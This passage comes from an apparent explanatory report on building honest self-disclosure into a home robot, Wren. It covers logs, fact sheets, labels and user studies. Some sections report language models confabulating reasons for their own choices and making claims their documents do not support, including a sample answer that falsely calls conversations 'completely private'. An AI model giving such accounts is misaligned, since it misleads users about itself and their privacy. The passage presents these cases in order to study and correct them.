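People also misstate their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance between these people and their models, which detect that something has happened and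 then give a made-up account of what it was.

Marta may forgive Wren for being no better than a person at explaining why it did something. But a robot, unlike a person, can keep a record of what led to a choice.

### Answering from a log

The maker's software can record every message that passes between Wren's parts. Here is an invented log of the evening greeting, more detailed than the one Wren keeps now.

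| Time | Part | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19:06:11 | Camera | 12 frames, average brightness 14% |
| 19:06:12 | Face recognition | Anna 0.64, Marta 0.61, their mother 0.23 |
| 19:06:12 | Naming rule | Use the highest score above 0.60: "Anna" |
| 19:06:12 | Prompt software | Speaker is Anna; added her last four conversations |
| 19:06:14 | Language model | "Good evening, Anna. How was choir?" |
| 19:06:14 | Loudspeaker | Played the reply |

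Wren can use this to answer, "I mistook your face for Anna's. Her match scored 0.64 and yours 0.61, and I use the name with the higher score." Every part of that answer comes from an entry, so different events would have produced a different answer.

A reader can also use the log to distinguish the causes that the language model could not. If somebody had swapped the sisters' names at setup, Marta's face would probably have matched "Anna" clearly, perhaps by 0.73 to 0.42, instead of producing a near tie. If Anna had just crossed the hall, the log would show a strong match for her a second earlier and no new comparison when Marta came in.

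Because the naming rule is fixed, the maker can also work out what Wren would have done under different conditions. Without Anna's template, Wren would have said "Marta", because Marta's score of 0.61 is above the threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.63 would not have helped, because Anna's score would still have passed. A rule that makes Wren ask whenever the top two scores are less than 0.05 apart would have prevented the mistake. This kind of explanation is more useful to the maker than an apology about the light because it shows what to fix.

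Wren should be careful about blaming the darkness, because the log shows that the hall was dark but not that this caused the mix-up. Marta could switch the lamp on and let Wren look again. If the scores were then 0.74 for her and 0.43 for Anna, the darkness would be a likely cause, although a better viewing angle could also explain the change. The maker could find out more by storing the pictures, brightening them and repeating the comparison, but then Wren would be keeping pictures of people in their home. Without stored pictures, Wren can reasonably say, "It was dark, which may be why."

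Logs show the reasons for Wren's movements in the same way, because the maker wrote its driving rules by hand. In an invented example, Marta asks why Wren stopped in the doorway. The log might show an obstacle 14 centimetres ahead, a rule to stop for anything closer than 20 centimetres, and a command setting the wheel speed to zero. Marta can then look for the obstacle.

### Where the log stops

The log shows that the language model had received a conversation in which Anna mentioned choir. This only partly answers "Why did you ask about choir?", because the log doesn't record what happened inside the model.

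The maker can test whether that conversation mattered by running the model again. In an invented example, the maker sends the original input 50 times, because the model's wording varies, and 41 of the replies mention choir. It then removes the sentence about choir and sends the rest 50 times, and none of the replies mention choir. This is good evidence that the sentence caused the question, and it doesn't rely on the model's explanation of itself. The maker needs the complete input and the model version for this test, so the log has to include both.

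The test does not show why the model chose choir over Anna's dentist appointment, which was in the same conversations. Finding out would require looking inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a model's activations into descriptions in ordinary language. But in tools of this kind another language model writes the descriptions, and a fluent description could come from the text the first model was reading instead of from that model's inner workings. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem. *Would this change your answer?* found that interpretability tools did not improve results in its own evaluation of explanations, including on Qwen3-8B with written reasoning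 switched on.

Wren's maker could not use these tools anyway, because it only rents its language model.

### Models that turn pictures into movement

Some newer robots have no hand-written driving rules. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and an instruction, such as "go to the kitchen", and produces the movement commands itself. If Wren's maker switched to one, the log would contain the pictures, the instruction and the wheel speeds, but no entry for an obstacle and no rule for Wren to cite.

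In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Bear Häon and colleagues studied two open vision-language-action models, OpenVLA and π0, and found patterns in their activations that correspond to ideas such as speed and direction. Strengthening a pattern changed how the robot moved, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, so the patterns help to cause the movement. An engineer might use this to check whether the pattern for "slow" was active when a robot crept past a child. To explain why the robot moved slowly, the engineer would still have to find out what in the picture had activated that pattern.

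Some of these models write a short plan in words before the robot moves. The plan is useful to log, but the hint experiments are a reason to test whether it caused the movement before saying that it did.

The maker can also edit the pictures, much as it removed the sentence about choir. Suppose Wren swerves left in the hall. An engineer paints the cat out of the recorded pictures and runs the model again, and the command changes to straight ahead. If the engineer paints out the umbrella stand instead, the command is still to swerve left. So the cat mattered, but the model may have responded to any dark shape on the floor. The engineer can check this by putting a dark cushion in the cat's place.

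None of this is available to Marta when she asks. Until someone runs such tests, Wren can truthfully tell her that its steering software turned left and that it has no record of why.

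## Putting the disclosure into the robot

Wren can tell Marta "I have no record of why" only if someone has built that answer into it. The system prompt is the obvious place to start, but robots' prompts tend to leave out the facts that a disclosure needs.

*Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies of social robots that used language models. None of their prompts stated what the robot's body or sensors couldn't do, and none had the robot tell people that it was using a language model. The ten studies were a selection rather than a complete survey, and some researchers may have informed participants in other ways. Wren's prompt has the same two gaps.

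Ashok and colleagues propose a template with eight parts. The examples for Wren are invented.

| Part | What it covers | Example for Wren | Prompts that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The robot's persona and social role | You are Wren, a cheerful home companion. | 9 of 10 |
| Capability boundary | What the robot can sense, reach, remember and access | You receive text, never pictures. You cannot cross a 2-centimetre step. | 0 |
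| Transparency | Whether and how it discloses that it is artificial and limited | If someone asks what you are, say that you are an AI. | 0 |
| Task | The main purpose of the conversation | Chat, set reminders and look into rooms on request. | 6 |
| Expectations and failure | What to do when something is unclear or goes wrong | If a request makes no sense, ask the person to repeat it. | 5 |
| Privacy | How the robot collects, stores and uses people's data | Do not repeat one resident's conversations to another. | 2 |
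| User adaptation | How to speak to a particular group | Use short sentences with Marta's mother. | 3 |
| Ethical red lines | What the robot must never say | Give no medical advice. | 3 |

They also held a workshop with 27 experts on human–robot interaction at a 2025 conference. The experts worked in three groups, and each group filled in one questionnaire. The groups agreed most about the risks of invented statements, manipulation and deception. They doubted that users can read a robot's personality from subtle cues, and thought that keeping a persona consistent over time depends more on the robot's memory than on its prompt. Neither the review nor the workshop tested whether a robot with all eight parts misleads people less.

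Ashok and colleagues call specifying a robot's identity in the prompt "necessary, but not sufficient", and the same is true of specifying its limits. The line about the 2-centimetre step lets Wren answer from a written source instead of a self-report. But the model may ignore the line or embellish it, and the line will be wrong if the maker fits bigger wheels and forgets to change it. The privacy line is even weaker, because once the software has sent Anna's conversations to the model, they are kept from Marta only if the model follows that line.

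### A procedure for building the answers

The maker can turn the facts it has gathered into answers in six steps.

1. Collect the questions people are likely to ask and sort them by source: a document, the log or a live reading. Questions without a source stay on the list, because Wren needs an answer to them too.
2. Write a fact sheet with one short entry for each fact. Behind each entry, the maker keeps the record that supports it, the date somebody last checked it and the parts of Wren it depends on. The entry about the 2-centimetre step, for example, depends on the wheels and the driving software. The whole sheet has a version number.
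3. Decide which entries Wren repeats word for word. These fixed statements should cover anything where a changed word could do harm, such as emergencies, medical advice and remote operators. The model can put the rest in its own words.
4. Connect questions about the present to live readings. If a check fails, Wren should say that it can't tell, instead of repeating the last result.
5. For other questions about Wren, send the model the question with the fact sheet and any relevant log entry. Instruct it to answer only from those and to say "I don't know" to any part they don't cover.
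6. At every update, recheck the entries that depend on the changed part and ask all the test questions again. Wren should also log each answer with the version of the sheet it used.

The software can still misinterpret a question. "Is anybody there?" could be about a remote operator or a noise at the front door. Wren can make such a mistake easier to notice by naming the subject in its answer: "No remote operator is connected."

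For live readings, the maker also has to decide how much detail to give. In *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026), one robot fetched water, crisps or fruit from another room while Pepper stayed with the participant. In one condition, Pepper used its voice and tablet to report which of seven states the other robot was in, such as searching, grasping or recovering from a failure. In the other, it gave no progress reports. Of the 30 participants, 83 percent preferred the condition with reports. Participants paid attention to the task 85 percent of the time with reports and 16 percent without, though more attention isn't necessarily better for people who want to do something else while they wait. In the condition with reports, Pepper also asked participants before the other robot tried again after a failure, so their preference may partly reflect being consulted.

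Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting states that people understand and leaving out raw sensor data. By the same reasoning, Wren should say "I'm stuck on the rug" and record its wheel motor readings only in the log.

### How often language models stray from their documents

Step 5 works only if the language model keeps to the material it is given. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with two fairly small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each question had three parts, and in most cases the reference material covered only one or two of them. When the prompt simply introduced the text as reference material, the models made unsupported claims about 71 and 90 percent of the parts it didn't cover. When the prompt also included the instruction "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the models to say when the material didn't cover part of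 a question, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent.

The remaining errors were subtler. The models often overstated the material, for example by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. One judge model found added claims in 2 and 8 percent of the parts that the material did cover, but a stronger judge found them in 17 and 19 percent. Wren's model could also overstate "about four in ten requests wrong with the television on", which is a good reason to have Wren repeat important entries word for word.

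Mohammadi's study is a pilot with 30 cases, and other tests have produced much worse results. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 39 models to answer strictly from a supplied text. They asked each question twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with the key information altered.

| Model | Answered without the necessary facts | Declined despite having them |
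|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 23% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, no written reasoning | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with written reasoning | 57% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 48% |

Most models tended to answer. OLMo tended to decline, and users would soon tire of a robot that declined half the questions it could answer. The rates may be higher than Mohammadi's because models are more likely to guess when a text lacks only one detail than when it omits the whole subject. A fact sheet can easily have both kinds of gap.

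A model can also deny something when it should say that it lacks the information. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked 27 models about features of the video game Minecraft that were newer than the documents they could search. One model replied that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item" and so gave no protection, although it exists and gives four armour points. Wren could make the same mistake if an update added voice recognition before anyone revised the sheet. It might tell Marta that it can't recognise voices, when the sheet just doesn't mention them.

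The models responded that they lacked the answer in 17 percent of cases without documents and in 56 percent after one search. When they could search up to twice more, the rate fell to 46 percent. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. These figures don't directly measure how well step 5 would work, because the models could also use what they had learned in training. Training one small model to respond that it lacked the answer raised its rate from 36 to 89 percent, but it then attempted only 44 percent of the questions it had the documents to answer.

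Several of the study's results favour a short sheet that the software sends to the model in full. The search missed the right passage for 9 percent of the answerable questions, and models were less likely to answer that they didn't know when they received ten passages instead of five. All ten models did better without the brief story that introduced each question. Wren's software should therefore leave out earlier conversation, such as the morning's chat about pillows, when it sends a question about Wren, unless the question makes no sense without it.

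Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, also found that models make more errors with long documents. Roig asked 35 open models about people and details that did not appear in the documents. With 32,000 tokens of text, or dozens of pages, the best model invented answers 1.2 percent of the time and other leading models 5 to 7 percent. With 200,000 tokens, every model exceeded 10 percent. Wren's single page is far shorter than anything in this test.

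Roig's results also show that a maker can't choose a model by its general accuracy. One large Qwen model got about 90 percent of all questions right but invented answers to more than 20 percent of those about things that weren't there.

Most of the models in these studies are small or open, so Wren's maker has to test GPT-6 Astra with its own sheet. The test should include questions that the sheet answers fully, partly and not at all, and the maker should repeat it on different days. In one of Mohammadi's cases, a model set to minimum randomness gave the same result in nine of ten runs, and the opposite result in all three runs six days later.

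No instruction will help if the sheet itself is wrong. Mohammadi cites an experiment by Setiawan in which telling models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when the evidence was misleading.

### What belongs on the box, the website and the robot

Privacy researchers have already worked out how to divide information between a package and a website. For *Ask the Experts* (2020), 22 privacy and security experts answered three rounds of questions about what buyers of connected devices need to know. The resulting label has a first layer on the box, with what most people would understand and find important, and a second layer online with the details. All 15 consumers who saw a prototype understood the first layer. Some found parts of the second difficult, but all 15 wanted it included.

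However, people may never reach the second layer. In the survey *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?*, 518 buyers of connected devices saw three labels of varying complexity, each with a QR code. They preferred the two fuller labels and used them correctly. Teaching them what the QR code was for helped them understand it but only modestly affected whether they scanned it. In *Internet of Things Security and Privacy Labels Should Empower Consumers*, Cranor, Agarwal and Emami-Naeini argue for printing the most relevant security and privacy information next to the code.

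Wren's maker should therefore print on the box anything that might stop someone buying the robot.

| Channel | What to put there | Why | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | AI, camera and microphones; remote operators; 30 days of stored transcripts; the 2-centimetre step | The buyer can still decide against it | Nobody can correct it after printing |
| Website | The fact sheet with its earlier versions; the training statement; full test results | There is plenty of room, and the maker can update it | Few people may visit |
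| Speech | The AI notice; answers to questions; "A person is now looking through my camera" | It reaches visitors, and people who can't read a screen | It is gone once spoken, and others can overhear it |
| Screen or app | Whether the camera and face recognition are on; log entries; deletion controls | People can reread it in private | Visitors don't have the app |
| Indicator light | Whether the camera has power | Anyone who can see it can check at a glance | It can't show who is watching |

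Speech should not be the main channel for every disclosure, and most of the people Bell and colleagues interviewed preferred to get privacy information from the packaging or a website. But a visiting plumber has never seen the packaging, so only speech will reach him in time.

The light should have only one meaning, since visitors to a home can't be expected to learn a colour code. If the maker wires the light to the camera's power supply, it will still work when the software that answers "Is your camera on?" has crashed.

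### Children, people with dementia and disabled people

Doğan and colleagues argue that one standard explanation won't suit everybody, and make four recommendations. They support the recommendations with arguments and an imagined robot rather than an experiment, so a maker should treat them as a starting point for its own tests.

The first is to fit the form of an explanation to the person. A young child may need a short, concrete sentence and a picture. A deaf resident won't hear Wren announce that an operator has connected, so the app has to show the message and ideally make the phone vibrate. A blind resident can't see the indicator light and needs the spoken version. If Marta's mother had dementia, she might not remember an opening statement from the morning, so Wren would help her more by repeating the relevant fact when it matters, such as when an operator connects.

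The second recommendation is to design explanations together with the people who will hear them. Someone with dementia may find frequent reminders reassuring, patronising or upsetting, and an engineer can't tell which without involving that person. Carers can advise, but their wishes may differ from those of the person they care for.

Third, the robot should adapt first to groups of similar users, then to individuals as it gathers feedback. Wren's maker could write a standard version, a version for children and an easy-to-read version, and check all three against the same records. Fine-tuning a separate model for every resident would be expensive, and nobody could check what each one might output.

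Residents, or someone they trust, should choose the version in the app. Wren shouldn't use a person's face or voice to guess which version they need. Doğan and colleagues warn that models trained mainly on neurotypical people may misread the gaze or speech of neurodivergent people, and that an explanation from the robot, such as "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable", can make the mistake worse.

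The fourth recommendation is to build small datasets with underrepresented users. For a disclosure, the dataset could contain 200 (an invented number) real questions from children, people with dementia and disabled people, with answers they helped to word. The maker could then use the questions in step 6.

Doğan and colleagues also point out that tailored explanations can make a robot seem more competent than it is, and that people sometimes need only a brief explanation, or none until they ask.

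### When a simple answer becomes misleading

Every simple version leaves something out. It becomes misleading when the missing part would have changed what the listener does or agrees to.

| Full fact | Fair short version | Misleading short version |
|---|---|---|
| A remote operator can connect, see through the camera and steer | "Sometimes a person far away looks through my camera. I'll tell you when." | "I have helpers." |
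| Wren gets about four in ten requests wrong with the television on | "I get a lot wrong when the television is on." | "I can't hear you when the television is on." |
| "Forget my face" deletes the template but not the transcripts | "I've deleted your face. My maker still has what you said this month." | "I've forgotten you." |

The misleading version about the television exaggerates the limit, even though it sounds modest. Marta might turn the television up to have a private conversation, while Wren kept sending what it picked up to the speech company.

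It is sometimes better to explain a technical word than to remove it. The repository that hosts *Is a Trustmark and QR Code Enough?* also summarises a 1,505-person study of Apple's app privacy labels, in which participants had trouble with words such as "identifiers" and "linked". Another study summarised there, of 2,500 broadband customers, found that technical terms on labels caused confusion but became usable with a brief explanation. A robot should probably keep the term "face template" and explain it briefly, because people need the term to understand what they are deleting.

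### Wren's complete disclosure

This is Wren's spoken opening, in 56 words:

> Hello, I'm Wren, an AI robot. My camera checks faces to see whether I know someone. What you say goes to companies online, and my maker keeps a transcript for 30 days. Sometimes a person looks through my camera, and I'll tell you when. I often mishear if the television is on. You can ask me for more details.

The opening disclosure takes about 25 seconds, so Wren gives it in full at setup and to people it doesn't recognise. At the start of other sessions, "I am an AI" is enough. The disclosure can't serve as a request for consent, because Wren scans a visitor's face before the disclosure begins.

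The fact sheet below is number 12, which the maker checked on 1 December 2026. The version for users leaves out the right-hand column. As before, everything is invented except the description of GPT-6 Astra's training data.

| Subject | What the sheet tells users | Record |
|---|---|---|
| What Wren is | Wren is an AI robot. Its replies come from GPT-6 Astra, a language model made by OpenAI. | Rental contract; server settings |
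| Training | OpenAI trained the model on text, images, sound and video. We give it written instructions. We have not trained or tested Wren for dementia care. | OpenAI's summary; our training and test records |
| Movement | Wren stops at steps of 2 centimetres or more. It may need a remote operator to get off a rug. | Wheel tests |
| Hearing | Wren gets about two in ten requests wrong in a quiet room and about four in ten with the television on. | Request tests |
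| Health and emergencies | We forbid Wren to give medical advice, but it may sometimes break this rule. Do not rely on Wren to get help after a fall. | System prompt; rule tests; 20 staged falls |
| Recognition | Wren compares every face it sees with those your household has stored. It fails to recognise residents about 3 times in 100. With three faces stored, it gives about 3 in 1,000 strangers a resident's name. | Face recognition tests |
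| Storage | Face templates, which are lists of numbers computed from faces, stay on the robot until you delete them. We keep transcripts and a log of greetings online for 30 days. | Software settings; storage settings |
| Remote operators | An operator can see through the camera and steer Wren. Wren announces when one connects. | Operator contract; connection tests |
| Use of conversations | We do not train on your conversations, and our contracts forbid our suppliers to do so. | Data-use policy; supplier contracts |
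| Your choices | Say "Forget my face" or use the app to delete your template. Ask us to delete transcripts. Visitors can ask a resident to switch recognition off. | Deletion tests |

And these are Wren's answers to six questions:

| Question | Wren's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How did you learn to talk? | "OpenAI trained my language model on text, images, sound and video. My maker gives it written instructions." | Looked-up answer, from the fact sheet |
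| How did you know it was me this morning? | "At 7:42 my face recognition matched you with the face stored under your name." | Looked-up answer, from the log |
| Is anyone watching through your camera? | "My camera is on. No remote operator is connected." | Live reading of the camera and the operator connection |
| Will you get help if I fall? | "Please don't rely on me for that. I called for help in 20 staged falls, but that's too few to be sure." | Fixed statement, from the staged falls |
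| Did you learn from children's voices? | "I don't know. The company that trained my speech recognition hasn't told my maker." | Fixed statement, from the company's reply |
| Why did you ask about my pillow? | "You mentioned a new pillow on Tuesday, and my software gave me that conversation. I have no record of why I picked it." | Looked-up answer, from the log; no source for the choice itself |

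The third answer is narrower than "Nobody is watching" because the software checks only for operators. It wouldn't detect an intruder who had broken into the camera feed.

### A bad answer and its repair

Suppose Marta asks, "Does anyone read what I tell you?" Sheet 12 doesn't cover this, but it does state that nobody may train on her conversations. The language model infers too much from that and answers, "No, your conversations are completely private." A contract that forbids training on transcripts doesn't determine who can read them. Mohammadi put such traps in the test material on purpose, but a maker can easily create one by accident.

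With the instruction from step 5, Wren should give a better answer: "Nobody is allowed to train AI on what you tell me. I don't know whether anyone reads it." That is honest, but the maker can find out who reads the transcripts, and should. Its access records show that support staff can open a transcript when a customer reports a fault (another invented detail). The maker therefore adds an entry to sheet 13, which Wren repeats word for word: "My maker's support staff can read a transcript if someone reports a fault. My maker deletes transcripts after 30 days."

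The maker also adds the question to its tests in several wordings, including "Is this just between us?", which doesn't mention reading. It then searches the logged answers to find other households that heard the false one, and gives them and Marta the correct answer.

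## Testing what people understand and how they react

Wren's maker can check every entry in sheet 13 against a record, but no record shows what Marta understood. She may have heard "I often mishear if the television is on" and still set her mother's medicine reminder during the evening news. The maker can only find out what users understand by testing the disclosure on people.

Such a test has to measure understanding, trust, liking and correct use separately. Marta understands Wren if she can say correctly what it does or would do. She trusts it to the extent that she is willing to rely on it, and she likes it if she enjoys having it around. She uses it correctly if, for example, she turns the television off before asking for something important. An accurate warning about falls should lower her trust in Wren to get help, so a maker that judged the warning by trust alone would mistake its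 success for failure.

### Feeling informed

People are poor judges of how well they understand a robot. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks while a robot patrolled a rehabilitation unit whose patients were mostly elderly. The robot alerted staff when it detected a fall, a patient standing alone or a door that should have been open. The staff repeatedly answered six multiple-choice questions about the robot, such as what it does after a closed-door alarm, and rated how sure they were of each answer.

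Nineteen of them answered both just before and just after a hands-on tutorial. All the scores below run from 0 to 1.

| | Before the tutorial | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, topics the tutorial explained | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Confidence, same topics | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Correct answers, topics it did not explain | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Confidence, same topics | 0.16 | 0.41 |

The tutorial made people much more confident about things it had not explained, while the small rise in correct answers on those topics could easily be chance. (Only two questions covered the explained topics, and as printed they are nearly identical.)

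Using the robot had a similar effect. The more hours people had spent logged into its app, the surer they were, even about features they could not have learned about. Their answers about those features got worse with use, with a correlation of −0.40. Some people filled in more than one of the 67 questionnaires behind that figure, so it is less certain than it looks. Gebellí and colleagues think this happened because the robot worked differently from what people intuitively expected and nothing corrected them.

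Asking users "Do you feel you understand Wren?" is therefore a bad test of a disclosure. Living with Wren for a year won't necessarily correct a user's misunderstandings either. If Marta believes that "Forget my face" also deletes her conversations, using Wren at home won't show her that she is wrong.

### A scale for perceived transparency

Researchers have often written their own questions about transparency, sometimes just one, such as "Is the robot transparent?" *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard replacement, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). People rate 26 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

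| Part of the scale | Statements | Example | Difference between a more and a less transparent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." | 1.13 |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." | 2.91 |
| Predictability | 9 | "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions." | 1.62 |

The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's scores vary, and all three are large.

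The researchers began with 64 statements. They showed 322 people pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. The eight versions varied in how well the robot explained itself and how easy it was to read and predict. The researchers then dropped statements that didn't clearly fit a group or largely repeated others. Next, 901 people watched one of two videos of Pepper and answered in English, German or Italian. Their answers fell into the same three groups. The fit was weaker in German, and people may interpret some statements differently across languages, so makers should be careful when comparing German scores with Italian ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues also advise reporting three scores instead of a single total.

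The scale measures perceived transparency, and none of its statements has a right answer. If Wren falsely told Marta that it recognised her by her smile, she could still sincerely agree that the explanation was clear. The statements cover only the robot's behaviour, not its training, the data it stores or its remote operators. The people who rated the robots had only watched them, so the scale still needs to be validated with people who interact with a robot directly. The scale also can't show which part of a disclosure worked, because in the picture study, making the robot more predictable also raised its explainability score.

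People who saw the more transparent Pepper trusted its performance more, by 0.73 standard deviations, and were somewhat more willing to accept it. This supports the scale, since researchers expect transparency and trust to go together. But a disclosure might raise trust without improving understanding, and the study did not test whether those people could predict anything about Pepper. A fluent false explanation might have raised trust just as much. A maker that uses the scale should also test what people know, and be concerned if their ratings improve but their test scores don't.

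### Watching a robot decide

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested what people understood about a small tracked robot that searched for humans. Its program contained six goals, such as avoiding obstacles, protecting its motors and detecting a human, and rules about which goal took priority. Forty-five people watched a five-minute video of the robot, and 23 of them also saw a display that highlighted each goal as it became active.

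Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why. A researcher marked the answers out of 6 without knowing which video each person had seen. People who had seen the display averaged 3.39, compared with 1.86 for the others (p = 0.0065). In a second experiment, 55 visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot itself, and there was again a clear advantage for the display (p = 0.0013).

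In the video experiment, 74 percent of people who saw the display said they understood the robot's objective, compared with 68 percent of people who didn't see it. A test based only on these self-assessments would have missed most of the improvement.

The display had labels such as "Detect Human", so some people may have read the answers off the screen. The display is meant to inform people, so this isn't a flaw in it, but their answers don't show whether they could have predicted what the robot would do in a new situation.

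The display may also have encouraged a wrong inference. Sixty-five percent of those who saw it said the robot was "thinking", compared with 36 percent of the others, although the two groups rated its intelligence about the same. It is hard to say how many were mistaken, since people use the word loosely. But makers can't assume that showing more of a robot's workings will make it seem more like a machine.

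In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot say its decisions aloud and found an improvement comparable to the display's. *Using Other Minds*, Wortham's thesis, reports that both methods helped in a large international sample. All these robots had goals and priorities that somebody had written down, as Wren's driving software does, but Wren's language model has no such list to read out.

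### Knowing more without doing better

Marta needs to use Wren well, and knowing more about a robot does not guarantee that. In *Improving HRI through robot architecture transparency*, Hindemith, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2021) measured both what people knew about a robot and how well they used it. They asked 81 people online to teach a simulated robot where three areas of a flat were. For each area, people had to move a figure into the robot's view, tell the robot to follow, lead it there and tell it that they had arrived.

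Everyone first watched a video of about eight minutes on how the robot's control system worked. Some then followed a tutorial to program the robot's behaviour by filling in on-screen forms. Some saw a live display of the robot's decisions during the task.

| Group | People | Taught all three areas within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 65% |
| Live display | 21 | 81% |
| Programming | 20 | 60% |
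| Both | 20 | 60% |

People who had programmed the robot knew significantly more about its control system (p = 0.006), but they were no more successful with it and rated it less usable (p = 0.011). The group with only the live display did best at the task but did not score significantly higher on the knowledge test. With about 20 people in each group, the gap between 81 and 65 percent could well be chance. Programming also took time, and some people never finished it.

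The group with neither aid averaged 39 percent on the knowledge test. Guessing among the three possible answers would have given about 33 percent, so the video seems to have taught them very little.

Across all groups, the people who completed the task knew more than those who didn't (p = 0.027). Hindemith and colleagues conclude that knowing how a robot works improves the interaction. That is plausible, but attentive people would probably do better on both the task and the test regardless of what they were taught.

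Many of those who failed treated the robot's chat window as a chatbot that would answer anything, and did not open the pop-up that listed the commands it understood. Others got the robot to follow them but never told it that they had arrived.

People who saw the robot as more humanlike rated it as more usable, but they seem to have been less successful with it. The evidence that they were less successful is borderline, since the paper gives two different p-values for the same comparison, 0.0158 and 0.0518. Failing may also have changed how people saw the robot.

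*Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that also had mixed results. Explaining how a robot functioned helped people notice errors in videos of it, but only about a third could detect errors that depended on how its control system worked.

It may work better to correct a particular misunderstanding when it appears. Vollmer (2025) had 150 people teach a virtual robot to solve a puzzle game, and used a language model to work out what each teacher was trying to do. Feedback based on those intentions helped significantly more than feedback on performance or no feedback. Similarly, if Marta holds up a letter and asks Wren to read it, Wren could tell her then that its language model never receives pictures.

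### When the explanation changes the story but not the decision

Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, studied a case where a misunderstanding could be dangerous. They showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot telling its user to take some medicine at 4 pm, although the user remembered 5 pm. In half the videos, the robot explained that someone had changed the schedule from an iPad, through the family's shared account. In the others, it gave no explanation. They also varied how sociable the robot was.

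When participants named the most likely reason for the conflict, the explanation made a large difference.

| Most likely reason | Without the explanation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| A fault in the robot or its settings | 20% | 19% |

Without the explanation, half the participants blamed the human. If Marta's mother already doubts her memory, a robot that just repeats "4 pm" could make her doubt it more, even when she is right.

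However, the explanation did not significantly change what people said they would do or how much they trusted the robot. Of those who chose one of the two times, 63 percent followed the robot when given the explanation, compared with 73 percent without it. Of the 35 people who thought somebody else had changed the information, 12 would still have taken the medicine at 4 pm.

Wang and colleagues call this overtrust. That may be too strong, because the video didn't show which time was right, and a relative might have updated the schedule on a doctor's advice. It would have been sensible to check with someone, but anyone who thought of that had to choose "other". After explaining that the schedule has changed, Wren should add, "Please check with your pharmacist before you take it," so that people don't have to think of checking themselves.

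### Information without a choice

Telling people what a robot will do with their data may not reassure them if they have no say in it. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 people four videos of a coaching session. In each video, an on-screen robot told a human coach what it had inferred from the client's activity tracker and calendar, including that a "date night" might mean sex.

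The videos differed in how much the robot told the client beforehand about its inferences, whether it asked permission to share them, and whether it spoke up unprompted during the session. People rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriately the robot handled privacy and how much they trusted it.

| Told the client beforehand | Asked permission | Spoke up unasked | Privacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
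| Little | No | Yes | 2.77 | 3.96 |
| More | No | No | 2.94 | 4.10 |
| Little | Yes | No | 4.17 | 4.46 |
| More | Yes | Yes | 4.75 | 4.81 |

Asking permission raised the privacy rating by about 1.6 points on average. Telling the client more without asking permission made no significant difference. But the study used only four of the eight possible combinations, so it can't fully separate the effect of the information from the effect of speaking up unasked. The evidence that information alone has no effect is therefore much weaker than the evidence that giving clients a choice matters, which is good.

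Wren currently says "A person is now looking through my camera" when an operator connects. Based on Nilgar and colleagues' results, Marta would probably prefer "May a person look through my camera?", as long as saying "no" keeps the operator out.

People may also ignore a disclosure. Many ignored the pop-up list of commands, and buyers of connected devices often ignore QR codes. One reply is that the maker should say less and say it when it matters. Another is that a notice can protect people who never read it, because a carer, journalist or regulator may read it and object.

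### Whether honesty costs closeness

If a companion robot keeps reminding people that it is a robot, they might enjoy its company less. Caroline van Straten and colleagues tested this with children and a NAO robot.

In a 2020 experiment, 144 children aged 8 and 9 met a robot, and some of them learned that it lacked human psychological capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness. Those children saw it as less alive and less like a person, and trusted it less, but they did not feel less close to it. In another experiment, with 168 children aged 7 to 10, some learned that a person was controlling the robot remotely. They saw it as less autonomous and less humanlike, but their trust and closeness did not measurably change.

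So in one of the two experiments, honesty reduced the children's trust in the robot but not their closeness to it. But each child met the robot only once, and honesty might do more harm to a bond that forms over months at home.

Some people would accept that loss. The British *Principles of Robotics*, which Wortham and colleagues cite, say that a robot's machine nature should be transparent and that its design should not deceive vulnerable users. A person who believes that a robot cares about her may tell it things she would otherwise keep to herself, and in Wren's case a company stores what she says for 30 days. If she would stop confiding in Wren once she knew how it works, her closeness to it depended on her not knowing. On this view, the drop in the children's trust also looks less worrying, since children who trust a robot because they think it has feelings trust it for a false reason.

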